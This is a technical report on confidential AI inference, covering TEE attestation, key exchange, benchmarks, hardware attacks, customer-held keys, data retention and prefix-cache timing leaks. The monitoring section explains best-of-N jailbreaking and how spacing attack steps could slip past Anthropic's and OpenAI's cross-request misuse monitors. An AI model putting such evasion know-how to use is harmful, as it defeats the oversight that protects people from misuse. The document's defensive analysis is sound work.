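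An ordinary TLS connection may end at a load balancer outside any TEE. To keep the provider out, the hospital's own software has to do the checking that the KMS does for weights. In OpenPcc, the inference machine creates a key pair at startup, with private key b and public key B. When the machine requests an attestation, Intel's service combines B with a nonce and includes the hash in the signed token:

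h = SHA-512(nonce, B)

The hospital's software receives the token and B through a gateway and runs three checks. It verifies the token's signature. It compares the token's claims, including the measurements and the GPU's settings, with its own policy. Then it recomputes h from the B it received and checks that the result matches the h in the token. Without this last check, an attacker in the middle could forward a genuine token with their own public key, and the hospital would encrypt the note so that the attacker could read it.

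If all three pass, the hospital's software generates its own pair, a and A. The two sides can then calculate the same secret S without sending it:

S = ECDH(a, B) = ECDH(b, A)

ECDH is a standard calculation that combines one side's private key with the other's public key, giving both sides the same secret, S. Each side turns S into a 256-bit session key and uses it with AES-GCM. The hospital sends the encrypted prompt along with its public key, A. The gateway can route the request but can't read it, so it doesn't need to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

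In Cohere's service, the customer's software also encrypts requests to keys generated inside the TEE, using the Oblivious HTTP standard. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention another option: the customer encrypts the prompt with a KMS key whose policy allows only an attested TEE to decrypt. This suits a customer that already runs a KMS, but the prompts would then be vulnerable to the same kind of policy edit that threatens the weights.

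### Session keys and forward secrecy

The lifetime of the private keys determines how much a later theft exposes. In the Stanford prototype, the customer's computer and the TEE use temporary keys to agree on a new secret for every session. Once both sides have erased the temporary keys, an attacker who recorded the encrypted traffic and later steals a long-term key can't recompute the session key or read the old conversations. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy.

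OpenPcc offers a weaker version. The customer's pair is temporary, but the machine keeps b until it restarts. Since A travels unencrypted with each request, an attacker who recorded the traffic and later obtained b could compute every session key since the machine started. OpenPcc's designers say the attacker could not go back further than that. If the machine had run for a month without a restart, the theft could expose a month of prompts from every customer it served. The operator could shorten the period by generating a new pair each time the machine fetches a new attestation, because the machine has to request a token then anyway.

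### Code that outsiders can check

A measurement is only a hash, which the hospital can use to check that the machine runs program X. If the hospital has never seen X's code, it can't rule out that X copies every prompt to a third party. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that everyone whose data enters the TEE be able to audit the source code. The loader can be public because it contains no secrets, since the weights and keys arrive only after it has started.

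Published source is not enough either, because whoever compiles the program can add code before compiling it. A reproducible build solves this, because anyone who compiles the published source gets the same file, bit for bit. The hospital or an auditor can then recompute the measurement and compare it with the attestation. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into a machine image. Where this isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or having an independent party build and vouch for it. They also advise leaving out unnecessary third-party libraries, because a flaw in any of them is a flaw inside the TEE.

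Few systems meet this standard. The OpenPcc paper surveys six designs and finds none that let an outsider rebuild the entire running system. Apple publishes the images it runs in a public log, but only part of the source. Google publishes neither for its Private AI Compute service. The paper gives OpenPcc full marks on all seven of its criteria, but the prototype boots from an ordinary Debian Linux image without a reproducible build or a public log of measurements, and the relay that would hide customers' internet addresses doesn't exist yet. The paper lists all of these as future work. The prototype's client also accepts processors reported as out of date, so it could send a prompt to a machine with known, unpatched flaws.

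Cohere put its encrypted tier, Model Vault Encrypted, on sale on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company planned to open the full serving software so auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or export data. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens once, when the machine boots, or with every request. A Cohere director said every inference returns an attestation report. Customers would have to check these reports as they arrive to notice a change during a long session.

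### What the designers exclude

Cohere's *Security Model* lists the remaining risks of its service, and both NVIDIA and OpenPcc's designers publish similar lists.

| System | Whom it should keep out | What its designers exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Cohere's staff, the cloud provider, other tenants | Side channels; deep physical access to the hardware; message sizes, timing and the name of the model; an operator who stops the service |
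| *OpenPcc* | The service provider and the cloud provider | Side channels; denial of service; malicious instructions in prompts; components outside the inference machine |
| NVIDIA's reference design | Administrators of the machines, storage and network | A malicious program from the model provider; bugs in the inference code; applications that log prompts; a compromised key-release administrator; side channels; physical attack; denial of service |

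All three lists exclude side channels, which are indirect clues, such as timing or memory access patterns, that reveal something about hidden data. NVIDIA's list is the longest, partly because it includes human and application errors as well as hardware attacks. Cohere also acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware and cloud companies is closed source. Attestation proves that this firmware is genuine and gives its version, but customers can't inspect its code.

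### Measured costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, measured it, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports measurements made at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Cost of confidential mode |
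|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel Xeon processor, TDX | Llama 2 7B | 5.5–10.7% overhead |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4.4–7.5% lower throughput |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 3B and 32B models | 22% and 0.3% fewer queries per second |
| *OpenPcc* | One H100, TDX | Llama 3 8B | Median 6.7% longer wait for the first token, 3.8% slower generation |
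| Wang and colleagues | One H100, TDX | Mistral 7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0% and 17.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | About 3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, TDX, standard software settings | Several smaller models | 35–39% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the throughput in confidential mode. For Mistral, throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, which is 15.0% below normal operation. Customers also waited 22–28% longer for the first token, and the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

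Asad and Grunseid explain most of the spread. The GPU does its arithmetic at full speed, and the slowdown comes from the encrypted traffic to and from it. Each command from the processor to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A simulated step of text generation with about 181 commands took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in confidential mode. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one bundle, the step took 2.5 milliseconds normally and 2.6 in confidential mode. Small models finish each step quickly, so the fixed delay per command takes up a larger share of the time, which fits the gap between Stanford's 3B and 32B results.

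Confidential.ai has a commercial interest in reporting small performance losses, and Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds. But they changed only the confidential mode between paired runs, and their explanation accounts for both their good and bad results. They also found that such tests go wrong easily. Because the GPU had not been reset properly, an early run showed a 16% loss on a workload that actually loses 2%. A provider that turns on confidential mode without tuning its software should expect results closer to Wang's than to theirs.

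Small services may not need a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that for Llama 2 7B with small batches, renting one could cost up to twice as much as running the model in a TEE on an Intel processor. At batches of 128 requests, the two cost about the same. The processor's cost advantage disappears for models that don't fit in one processor's memory. Spreading the work over two processors raised TDX's overhead to 12–24% and SGX's to as much as 230%.

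Attestation adds a cost at the start of a session. Stanford's prototype needed 2–6 seconds at the start of each chat. In OpenPcc a fresh attestation took 2,032 milliseconds, but the gateway caches the token and many requests share it. With N requests per token, the cost per request is

2,032/N + 1.53 milliseconds

The added time per request is 21.9 milliseconds with 100 requests and 3.6 with 1,000. At the measured speed, one stream of 128-token answers would produce about 206 requests in the five minutes that an attestation token lasts, which adds roughly 11 milliseconds to each. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports no measurable slowdown from its attestation layer compared with an ordinary confidential VM. In June 2026 NVIDIA's GPUs did not yet support the newer Intel and AMD technologies that connect a TEE directly to a device. Those technologies should reduce the overhead of encrypted transfers.

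### Administrators and approved programs

An attacker who controls the key-release policy doesn't have to break the hardware. They can add their own program's measurement to the approved list and run the program on a genuine chip. The attestation is accurate and matches the list, so the KMS releases the DEK. This is another form of the policy edit from the previous section, so RAND's advice that two people approve sensitive changes also applies to the list. Prompts face the same risk if the hospital's software takes its approved measurements from the provider. A public log of measurements like Apple's helps, because outsiders can see when the provider approves a new program.

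An approved program can also leak data itself. An inference server that writes prompts to an ordinary debugging log will pass every attestation, because it is the program the owner approved. NVIDIA leaves it to the application's developer to prevent such leaks. To limit them, OpenPcc's image omits remote login, the command shell and administrator accounts, and exposes a single port for inference and attestation. But these restrictions don't stop a developer from adding a logging line to the next version, and only someone who reads the code before approving it will notice.

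### Side channels

According to AMD's *TDXRay* notice, researchers have built a tool that runs on the host and traces the memory accesses of confidential VMs protected by Intel TDX, down to individual cache lines (small blocks of memory, typically 64 bytes). AMD considers these techniques known and outside the threats that SEV-SNP is meant to stop. AMD tells developers to write code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

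Cryptographic libraries often follow that advice. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, points out that language models, by contrast, produce a regular series of memory accesses as they generate text one token at a time, and that researchers have not systematically studied what an observer could learn from those accesses inside a TEE. How much of a prompt leaks this way is therefore unknown.

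On GPUs without confidential mode, some information can leak between tenants. *PAGE404* (2026) demonstrated this on NVIDIA's GH200 chip, using partitions meant to isolate tenants. From one partition, researchers could estimate how many tokens a model in another had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They recovered lengths and workload types, not text, and the result does not show that the same leak exists in confidential mode. Cohere avoids this kind of sharing by giving each customer dedicated hardware.

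### Physical attacks and forged attestations

In October 2025, researchers showed that they could defeat the memory encryption of current server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe placing a device between the processor and its memory to watch the encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so unlike AES-GCM with a fresh nonce, it always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise when a value recurs and infer secrets from the pattern. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces a related 2025 attack, Battering RAM, to the same cause. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on each write, but according to Chuang and colleagues, server chips dropped this to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

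An attack on one machine can expose data that the machine never held. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies attestations from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. With it, they could sign attestations for software running with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting a report from a different computer as their own. If a KMS accepts any genuine chip, someone with one such compromised machine at home could request the DEK for a model they have never hosted, and the KMS would encrypt it to their key. The same attack could trick a customer's software into encrypting prompts to them.

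The chip makers declined to treat this as a flaw they should fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice says that such physical attacks remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD gave the same answer about memory aliasing in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also considers a fix through a processor update impossible. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* notice describes fixes released in December 2025 for a firmware flaw that requires physical access, even though the flaw was outside the threats AMD promises to stop.

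The remaining defence is to control which machines may receive keys. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that the hardware is in a secure data centre or, more strictly, listing the individual processors that may receive secrets. TEE Anchor would have an organisation endorse particular machines in addition to the chip maker's attestation. In a well-guarded data centre, an attacker has to get past the guards to install the device. But these checks require customers to trust the company that runs the building, which many of them adopted TEEs to avoid doing.

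Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that extracts the root secret behind attestations from AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. AMD derives the signing key for each firmware version from that secret, so an attacker who steals it can make a vulnerable machine pass as an updated one. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes another attack on AMD's chips, called Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud host could read a confidential VM's memory and forge attestations. The motherboard's firmware, which the cloud company controls, should lock a set of memory-routing controls during startup, but malicious firmware could leave them open. A TEE is supposed to prevent both attacks, because the attacker is the host itself. AMD does fix flaws of this kind, including one that let a host corrupt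 a running VM, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, but a KMS policy that accepts old firmware gets no benefit from the fixes.

### Reused secrets in partly shielded inference

Some developers want to run a private model on a customer's own device, where the GPU has no confidential mode. The TEE on the processor then does only the small steps and sends the heavy multiplication to the untrusted GPU. To hide an intermediate result a, the TEE adds a random mask m before sending it. The GPU multiplies by the weight matrix W and returns

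(a + m)W = aW + mW

The TEE subtracts mW to get the answer. But computing mW for a new random mask takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE wanted to avoid. Designers therefore have the TEE prepare a few masks, m₁ to m_K, and their products with W in advance. For each request it picks fresh random numbers α and combines the stored masks:

m = α₁m₁ + … + α_K m_K

The product mW is the same combination of stored products, so it takes little compute. The resulting masks look random, but they all lie in a space of only K dimensions, far fewer than the data they hide. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) proves that an attacker who collects enough masked messages can identify this space and remove its effect. Fresh random numbers don't prevent this because they combine the same secrets each time, which is the same kind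 of mistake as reusing a nonce.

Saini and colleagues attacked a system in which the developer also shuffles the weights into a secret order to make a stolen copy useless. They recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes and showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. These secrets include the order, so the attacker can rebuild the original weights.

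A second attack defeated systems that check whether the GPU is computing correctly. These systems hide test inputs with known answers among the real inputs. One of them, Soter, builds all its tests from ten stored examples. An attacker who can tell the tests from the real inputs can answer the tests correctly and alter the other results without being detected.

Saini and colleagues assumed that the TEE was perfect, so better hardware protection would not stop either attack. A service that runs the whole model inside a confidential processor and GPU has no masks to attack. On devices without such a GPU, using a new mask for every request would remove the weakness, but the TEE would have to copy in the whole weight matrix and do the multiplication itself.

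## Keys for stored prompts, responses and logs

Attestation can protect a prompt while the model processes it, but not the several copies that a service usually writes to disk.

### Where the text goes

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's note into a chat application that the hospital buys from an AI company. The text may end up in:

- the conversation history, which lets the doctor reopen the chat later;
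- abuse-monitoring logs, which the provider keeps to investigate misuse;
- debugging traces, which record each step of a request so that engineers can find faults;
- a search index, which lets users look for words in old chats;
- backups of all of these.

Each stored copy has its own lifetime and often its own key. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists retention periods from hours to years, depending on the feature the customer uses.

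| What the customer uses | What Anthropic stores | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Structured outputs, which force the answer into a set format | The template for the format | Up to 24 hours after the last use |
| Batch processing, which answers many requests in one job | The jobs | 29 days |
| Code execution | Data in the container where the code runs | Up to 30 days |
| File uploads | The files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
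| Agents that Anthropic hosts | Transcripts of their sessions | Until the customer deletes them |
| Coding and office agents on users' own machines, where the organisation records their sessions | Transcripts | Six years by default |

Anthropic tells healthcare customers to keep patient information out of the template, because the template's cached copy doesn't get the same protection as a prompt. A template that listed patients' names as the permitted answers would break this rule. Customers can also export traces to a monitoring service of their choice, and that service's rules on access and deletion then apply.

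Search indexes are awkward to encrypt. AES-GCM uses a new nonce for each encryption, so the word "diabetes" turns into different ciphertext in every record, and a server can't search for it without decrypting the records. The search server therefore needs a readable index, at least in memory, and the service must also delete a chat's entries from that index when the doctor deletes the chat.

### Why logs hold passwords and personal data

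A prompt log stores whatever users type in one column of free text, so secrets are harder to find and protect there than in a customer database with a separate password column. Programmers paste whole configuration files, passwords included, when they ask why a program won't start. AI agents open files and run commands on their own, and the results become part of the next prompt. Code that records entire requests for debugging also records the API key sent with each one.

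Filters can remove some sensitive data from logs, such as API keys with a fixed prefix, but they can easily miss a password or diagnosis mentioned in an ordinary sentence. Logs are soon copied into indexes and backups, so it is safer to leave secrets out from the start, for example by logging a hash of the API key instead of the key.

### The DeepSeek database

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model. They found about 30 web addresses, most of which looked harmless. They then checked less common network ports, and two of these led to a ClickHouse database, a type that companies often use for logs. The database required no password, so anyone could query it from a web browser. Wiz reported that finding it took minutes.

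One table, log_stream, held more than a million entries, the oldest from 6 January. They contained users' chats, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems in readable form. Wiz believed an attacker might also have been able to read passwords and files from the server itself, depending on the database's settings, but its researchers did not try this. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

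Encrypting the database's disks would not have helped DeepSeek, because an attacker could query the database without taking the disk or copying its files. The database program needs the key to answer legitimate users' queries, so it decrypts each block as it reads it, and it would have done the same for a stranger's.

A password and a firewall rule would have stopped the exposure. Encrypting the sensitive fields before they reach the database is a second defence. The chat server encrypts the prompt and the answer under the tenant's data encryption key (DEK) and leaves the time, the error code and the machine's name readable. A stranger who queries the log then sees the prompts and answers only as ciphertext. Engineers who need the text must ask the KMS to unwrap the DEK, and the KMS records the request. They can no longer search the encrypted fields. The plain DEK must never be stored on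 the database server, where anyone who can read local files could find it.

Neither defence can undo a leak of API keys. The leaked keys work from anywhere until their owners replace them, so an exposed log can lead to break-ins on other systems.

### OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management

OpenAI's scheme for customer-held keys, Enterprise Key Management (EKM), covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. The customer's key encryption key (KEK) can be stored in the key management service of Amazon, Google, Microsoft or, for API projects only, Oracle. OpenAI uses a single Amazon identity for all its customers, so one customer could try to register another's key as its own. To prevent this, when OpenAI requests access to a customer's Amazon account, it sends an extra identifier that the customer's policy can check. On Oracle's cloud, the key must carry a tag with the customer's OpenAI organisation number.

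OpenAI generates the DEKs itself. Its servers keep them in memory, never on disk, and recheck them with the customer's KMS every hour. According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, letting the customer's KMS generate the DEKs and take part in every operation would be simpler but slower and more expensive, and every KMS outage would stop the service.

This cache determines how fast a customer can cut OpenAI off. If a server unwraps a DEK at 9:00 and the hospital disables its KEK at 9:10, the server can keep reading and writing with the cached DEK until about 10:00. An intruder on that server could also use the DEK for those 50 minutes. The server then has to unwrap the DEK again, and the hospital's KMS rejects the request. From then on, OpenAI can't read the old data or encrypt anything new, and the workspace stops working.

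OpenAI gives two different periods for replacing DEKs. In one FAQ answer, it gives 24 hours for encryption and an hourly cycle for decryption. In another, it gives about 60 minutes for each DEK and concludes that a stolen DEK would expose only one hour of data. Perhaps OpenAI creates a new DEK every day and rechecks the cached copies every hour, but the second answer doesn't describe that. A cautious customer should assume that a stolen DEK exposes a day of data. The customer may be able to work out the actual period from its own KMS log, where each new DEK should appear as one encryption request, although several servers may each be using their own DEK.

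#### What the KMS log counts

The customer's KMS log records each encryption or decryption of a DEK, not each message. On a day when the hospital's doctors send 5,000 messages under one DEK, the log might show one encryption and a couple of dozen decryptions. If a doctor then reopens a long chat that continued on 60 different days, OpenAI may have to decrypt 60 old DEKs to display it. OpenAI tells customers to expect fewer entries than messages, with spikes when cached DEKs expire or someone opens old conversations.

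An intruder with access to a cached DEK could therefore read all 5,000 messages without adding a line to the hospital's log. Copying a year of history is harder to hide because, with a new DEK each day, it takes at least 365 unwrappings, whereas stealing a model's weights usually takes only one. A sudden run of requests for old DEKs is worth an alert, though a legitimate export would look the same.

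#### Rotation and permanent loss

When the hospital rotates its KEK, the KMS creates new key material under the same name for new requests and keeps the old material so that old data stays readable. OpenAI doesn't re-encrypt the old data, so rotation doesn't protect that data if someone has already stolen the old material.

Switching to a KEK with a different name is a revocation, because the new key can't unwrap anything the old one wrapped. Some clouds let customers register an alias, a label they can move between keys. An administrator who moved the alias, thinking this would rotate the key, would make the organisation's whole history unreadable.

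A customer that loses its key or wants to turn EKM off has to start a new workspace without the old data. OpenAI advises customers to test revocation, but only in a sandbox. Anthropic lets customers rotate a key, but once they attach one they can't remove it or replace it with another. A hospital with a legal duty to keep its records should therefore hold a copy somewhere else.

### Deleting data by destroying its key

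Because losing a key is permanent, customers can also delete data by having its key destroyed, a method called crypto-shredding. Suppose a service keeps two million of the hospital's records on three sets of disks and in 30 nightly backups. To delete the records themselves, it would have to find every copy, and nobody could be sure that it had. If one KEK protects them all, the service can destroy that 32-byte key instead, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including those on tapes in a warehouse.

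A procedure from outside AI shows how a customer can partly check that revoking a key has worked. In its *Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK) Overview*, the database company Cockroach Labs tells departing customers to first revoke the database's access to their key. The database then fails to restart because it can't get the key. After seeing this failure, the customer deletes the database and doesn't have to wait for the provider to clear its disks.

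The method works badly for small deletions. If one patient asks the hospital to erase their records, destroying the hospital's KEK would erase everyone's. Giving the patient's records a separate DEK is not enough, because the old backups still contain the wrapped DEK and the KEK can still unwrap it. The service would need another layer of keys, one per patient, that it keeps out of the backups and can destroy individually.

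Cached DEKs keep working after the KEK is revoked, for up to an hour at OpenAI and Anthropic. An intruder who has copied a DEK out of memory can use it indefinitely to decrypt any ciphertext they hold that was encrypted with it.

Readable copies and copies encrypted under another key also survive the key's destruction. Under Anthropic's June 2026 guide to customer-managed keys, the customer's key covered backups but not caches, data kept for less than 24 hours, audit logs, telemetry or anything written before the customer attached the key. Anthropic explained that audit logs have to remain readable after a customer revokes its key so that the customer can meet its compliance duties. The hospital's application may also have logged the same prompts on the hospital's servers, where destroying the key has no effect.

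Courts can also forbid deletion. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a court in the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. A provider under such an order has to preserve the keys as well as the logs. The provider can't stop a customer who holds the KEK from destroying it, but a customer with its own duty to preserve evidence could break the law by doing so. As of August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

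### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider processes a request and stores neither the prompt nor the answer, so there is no stored text for a key to protect or a court to demand. OpenAI said the 2025 order did not affect its ZDR customers because it had never kept their data. The provider even sends the model's hidden reasoning back to the customer in encrypted blocks for the customer to store.

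Zero data retention agreements still let providers keep some data. Anthropic may keep text when the law requires it, and may keep text flagged by its automated safety systems for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that sort requests into harmful and harmless. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires it to report them.

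Customers can also end up outside the ZDR arrangement by accident. Batch jobs, uploaded files and code execution all need storage, and Anthropic's API generally accepts them from ZDR customers and stores the data under each feature's usual rules. ZDR also applies to one organisation at a time, so a hospital group that opens a second account has to ask for it again.

Zero data retention (ZDR) and customer-managed keys don't combine easily. On Anthropic's platform, a workspace with a customer's key has to retain data, since the key protects only what Anthropic stores. A customer must choose between having Anthropic store nothing and having it store data that the customer can inspect and cut off access to.

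### Monitoring that needs a memory

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew ZDR for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers who wanted these models had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reason that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until the model answers one. If each version has a chance p of getting through, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of N versions succeeds is

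1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.5% and 500 versions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 92%. A filter that keeps no record of requests has to stop all 500, but a monitor that stores them can detect one account asking almost the same thing 500 times. Anthropic also cited espionage and extortion campaigns, whose individual steps can look like ordinary work.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system had flagged it. Each access went into a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it longer.

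Many businesses turned the models down anyway. Companies in regulated industries would have had to add Anthropic to the list of firms that hold their data, notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow.

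OpenAI instead promised to keep ZDR in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, which also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that serious risks could emerge over several interactions. A company executive gave Axios the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a firm's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. But OpenAI argued that its staff did not need to see the text. The prompts and answers either stay on the customer's infrastructure or go into OpenAI's storage under keys that the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across them and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. Customers get the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI if they want to appeal.

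Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Gogia added that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some data, so the dispute was about who stores it.

#### Anthropic's move to customers' storage

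In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which gives up custody of the text but keeps the 30 days. It opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. For the hospital, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The hospital sets up storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account and encrypts it with its own key.
2. The service transfers prompts and answers there and promptly deletes its temporary copies.
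3. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, scans the stored data from time to time. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes occasional scans of 15 minutes.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" with the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the transcripts, but none of their text.
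5. The hospital's security staff read the transcripts and report back to Anthropic, which has received an alert but can't open the text.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's own version of the service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays inside its environment. EFS customers can't use batch jobs or Anthropic-hosted agents. If they add a customer-managed key, they also lose structured outputs on the most capable models.

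EFS makes Anthropic's design similar to OpenAI's. In both, the customer holds the text and the provider holds an alert, but the scanner still has to decrypt the text. A customer who withdraws the key therefore stops the scanner from reading it. The provider can then only refuse service, and Anthropic's API already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations whose retention settings don't meet its requirements.

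Anthropic's change of course weakens the claim that a provider has to hold the text itself. It doesn't show that the new arrangement catches as much misuse, and neither company seems to have published detection rates. Alerting the customer makes sense when a thief is using the hospital's stolen API key, since the hospital's staff can tell which requests were theirs. It makes much less sense when the customer is the attacker, because the provider then has to act on a category and a severity and can't rule out a false alarm.

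Detecting an attack carried out in steps also depends on how long data is kept and how long a period of traffic the software analyses at once. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) noted that Anthropic had argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but not for 30 days in particular, and had not disclosed the length of the period its software analyses. An attacker who spaced the steps further apart than that period might go unnoticed. An attack spread over several customers' stolen accounts would also be harder to piece together when each customer's text is stored separately.

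### What customers can check

People without an account can do little more than compare the companies' documents. Customers can check more, mostly about storage and keys. They can check much less about what the provider's software does with the text after decrypting it.

| Arrangement | What the customer can check | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's EKM | Each wrapping and unwrapping, in its own KMS log; the effect of revocation, in a sandbox | That servers erase cached DEKs; that no readable copies exist elsewhere |
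| Zero data retention | The contract and the published list of exceptions | That the provider writes nothing to disk |
| Anthropic's own 30-day storage | Access logs, if the customer is eligible for them | That reviewers follow the rules; that deletion happens on time |
| Anthropic's EFS | The stored text, who opened it, the use of the key, the Safety Cases | What the scanner does with the text; what metadata reaches Anthropic; how it defines misuse |
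| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The text and its access log, if it stays with the customer; the alerts | How the software reads the text; that only a category and severity reach OpenAI |

OpenAI's system has the least public technical detail. OpenAI promised a white paper for September 2026 but doesn't appear to have published one by early December. Anthropic published a paper about its June retention policy, but by late August it had given few technical details of EFS, and neither company had published an independent audit.

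Customers could check the scanner if it ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and they could inspect its code. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a privacy-infrastructure team at OpenAI, proposes combining encryption, TEEs and attestation for such safety checks. Tetali calls this an open area and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Publishing the detection rules would also help attackers avoid them. To prevent this, a provider might publish only the code that limits what leaves the TEE and load the rules as secret data. Customers could then verify that an alert contains only, for example, one of 16 categories and one of four severities. Those six bits are too few to carry a patient's note, but a dishonest provider could still write a rule that uses the choice of category to answer a question about the note.

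## Keeping one customer's cached prompts apart from another's

A prefix cache shared between customers can reveal one customer's prompt to another. The server answers faster when it has recently processed the same opening text, so an attacker can send a guess and time the answer to see whether the guess matches. Encrypting the cache doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never reads it.

### How a server finds a cached prompt

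A model has to read the whole prompt before it starts to answer, and much of that reading repeats earlier work. The hospital's application might send the same 2,000 tokens of instructions ahead of every doctor's note, and a chat application resends the whole conversation with each new message.

A token's key/value tensors depend only on that token and the tokens before it, so the server can reuse them up to the point where two prompts diverge. If the prompts differ in the first token, it can reuse nothing, even if the rest is identical.

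vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, cuts a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and gives each block an identifier. With H as a hash function, the identifiers form a chain:

h₀ = H(block₀)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, blockⱼ)

To look up a new prompt, the server computes h₀ and checks whether it has tensors under that identifier. If it does, it goes on to h₁, and so on until an identifier is missing. It reuses the matching blocks, computes the rest and stores the new ones. Because each identifier includes the previous one, a match on a late block means that all the earlier text matched too. If two prompts diverge at token 1,990, the server can reuse 124 blocks, but if they diverge at token 5, it can't reuse any. SGLang, another serving program, stores prompts in a tree and can match them to the exact token.

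Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how much time the cache saves on an NVIDIA A100 GPU running a 7-billion-parameter model. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds when the server computed everything and 32.8 milliseconds when it used the cache. With 1,447 shared tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds.

### What a fast answer gives away

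The identifiers depend on the text, not on who sent it. If the hospital has just sent a prompt and a stranger sends the same one to the same server, the stranger gets the fast answer, which reveals only that somebody recently sent this text.

NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* describes an attack on a travel assistant. One user asks for an itinerary for Orlando in August. An attacker tries Atlanta in June, then Orlando in June, and infers from the faster second response that the city matched. The attacker then tries other months and finds August. If the application adds the current date to each prompt, the attacker can also work out which day the user asked.

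NVIDIA simplified the example by letting the cache match single words. With 16-token blocks, an attacker has to guess a whole block correctly before seeing any difference. Addagada calculates that, with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a completely unknown block has about 10^83 possibilities. But many applications use fixed wording and change only a few details. If the hospital's application always sends "Summarise the record of patient number ...", an attacker who knows the wording has to guess only the number. An eight-digit number has 100 million possibilities, and checking one particular patient takes a single request. Large blocks therefore make an unknown prompt hard to reconstruct but do little to stop an attacker from checking a specific guess.

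### Measured attacks

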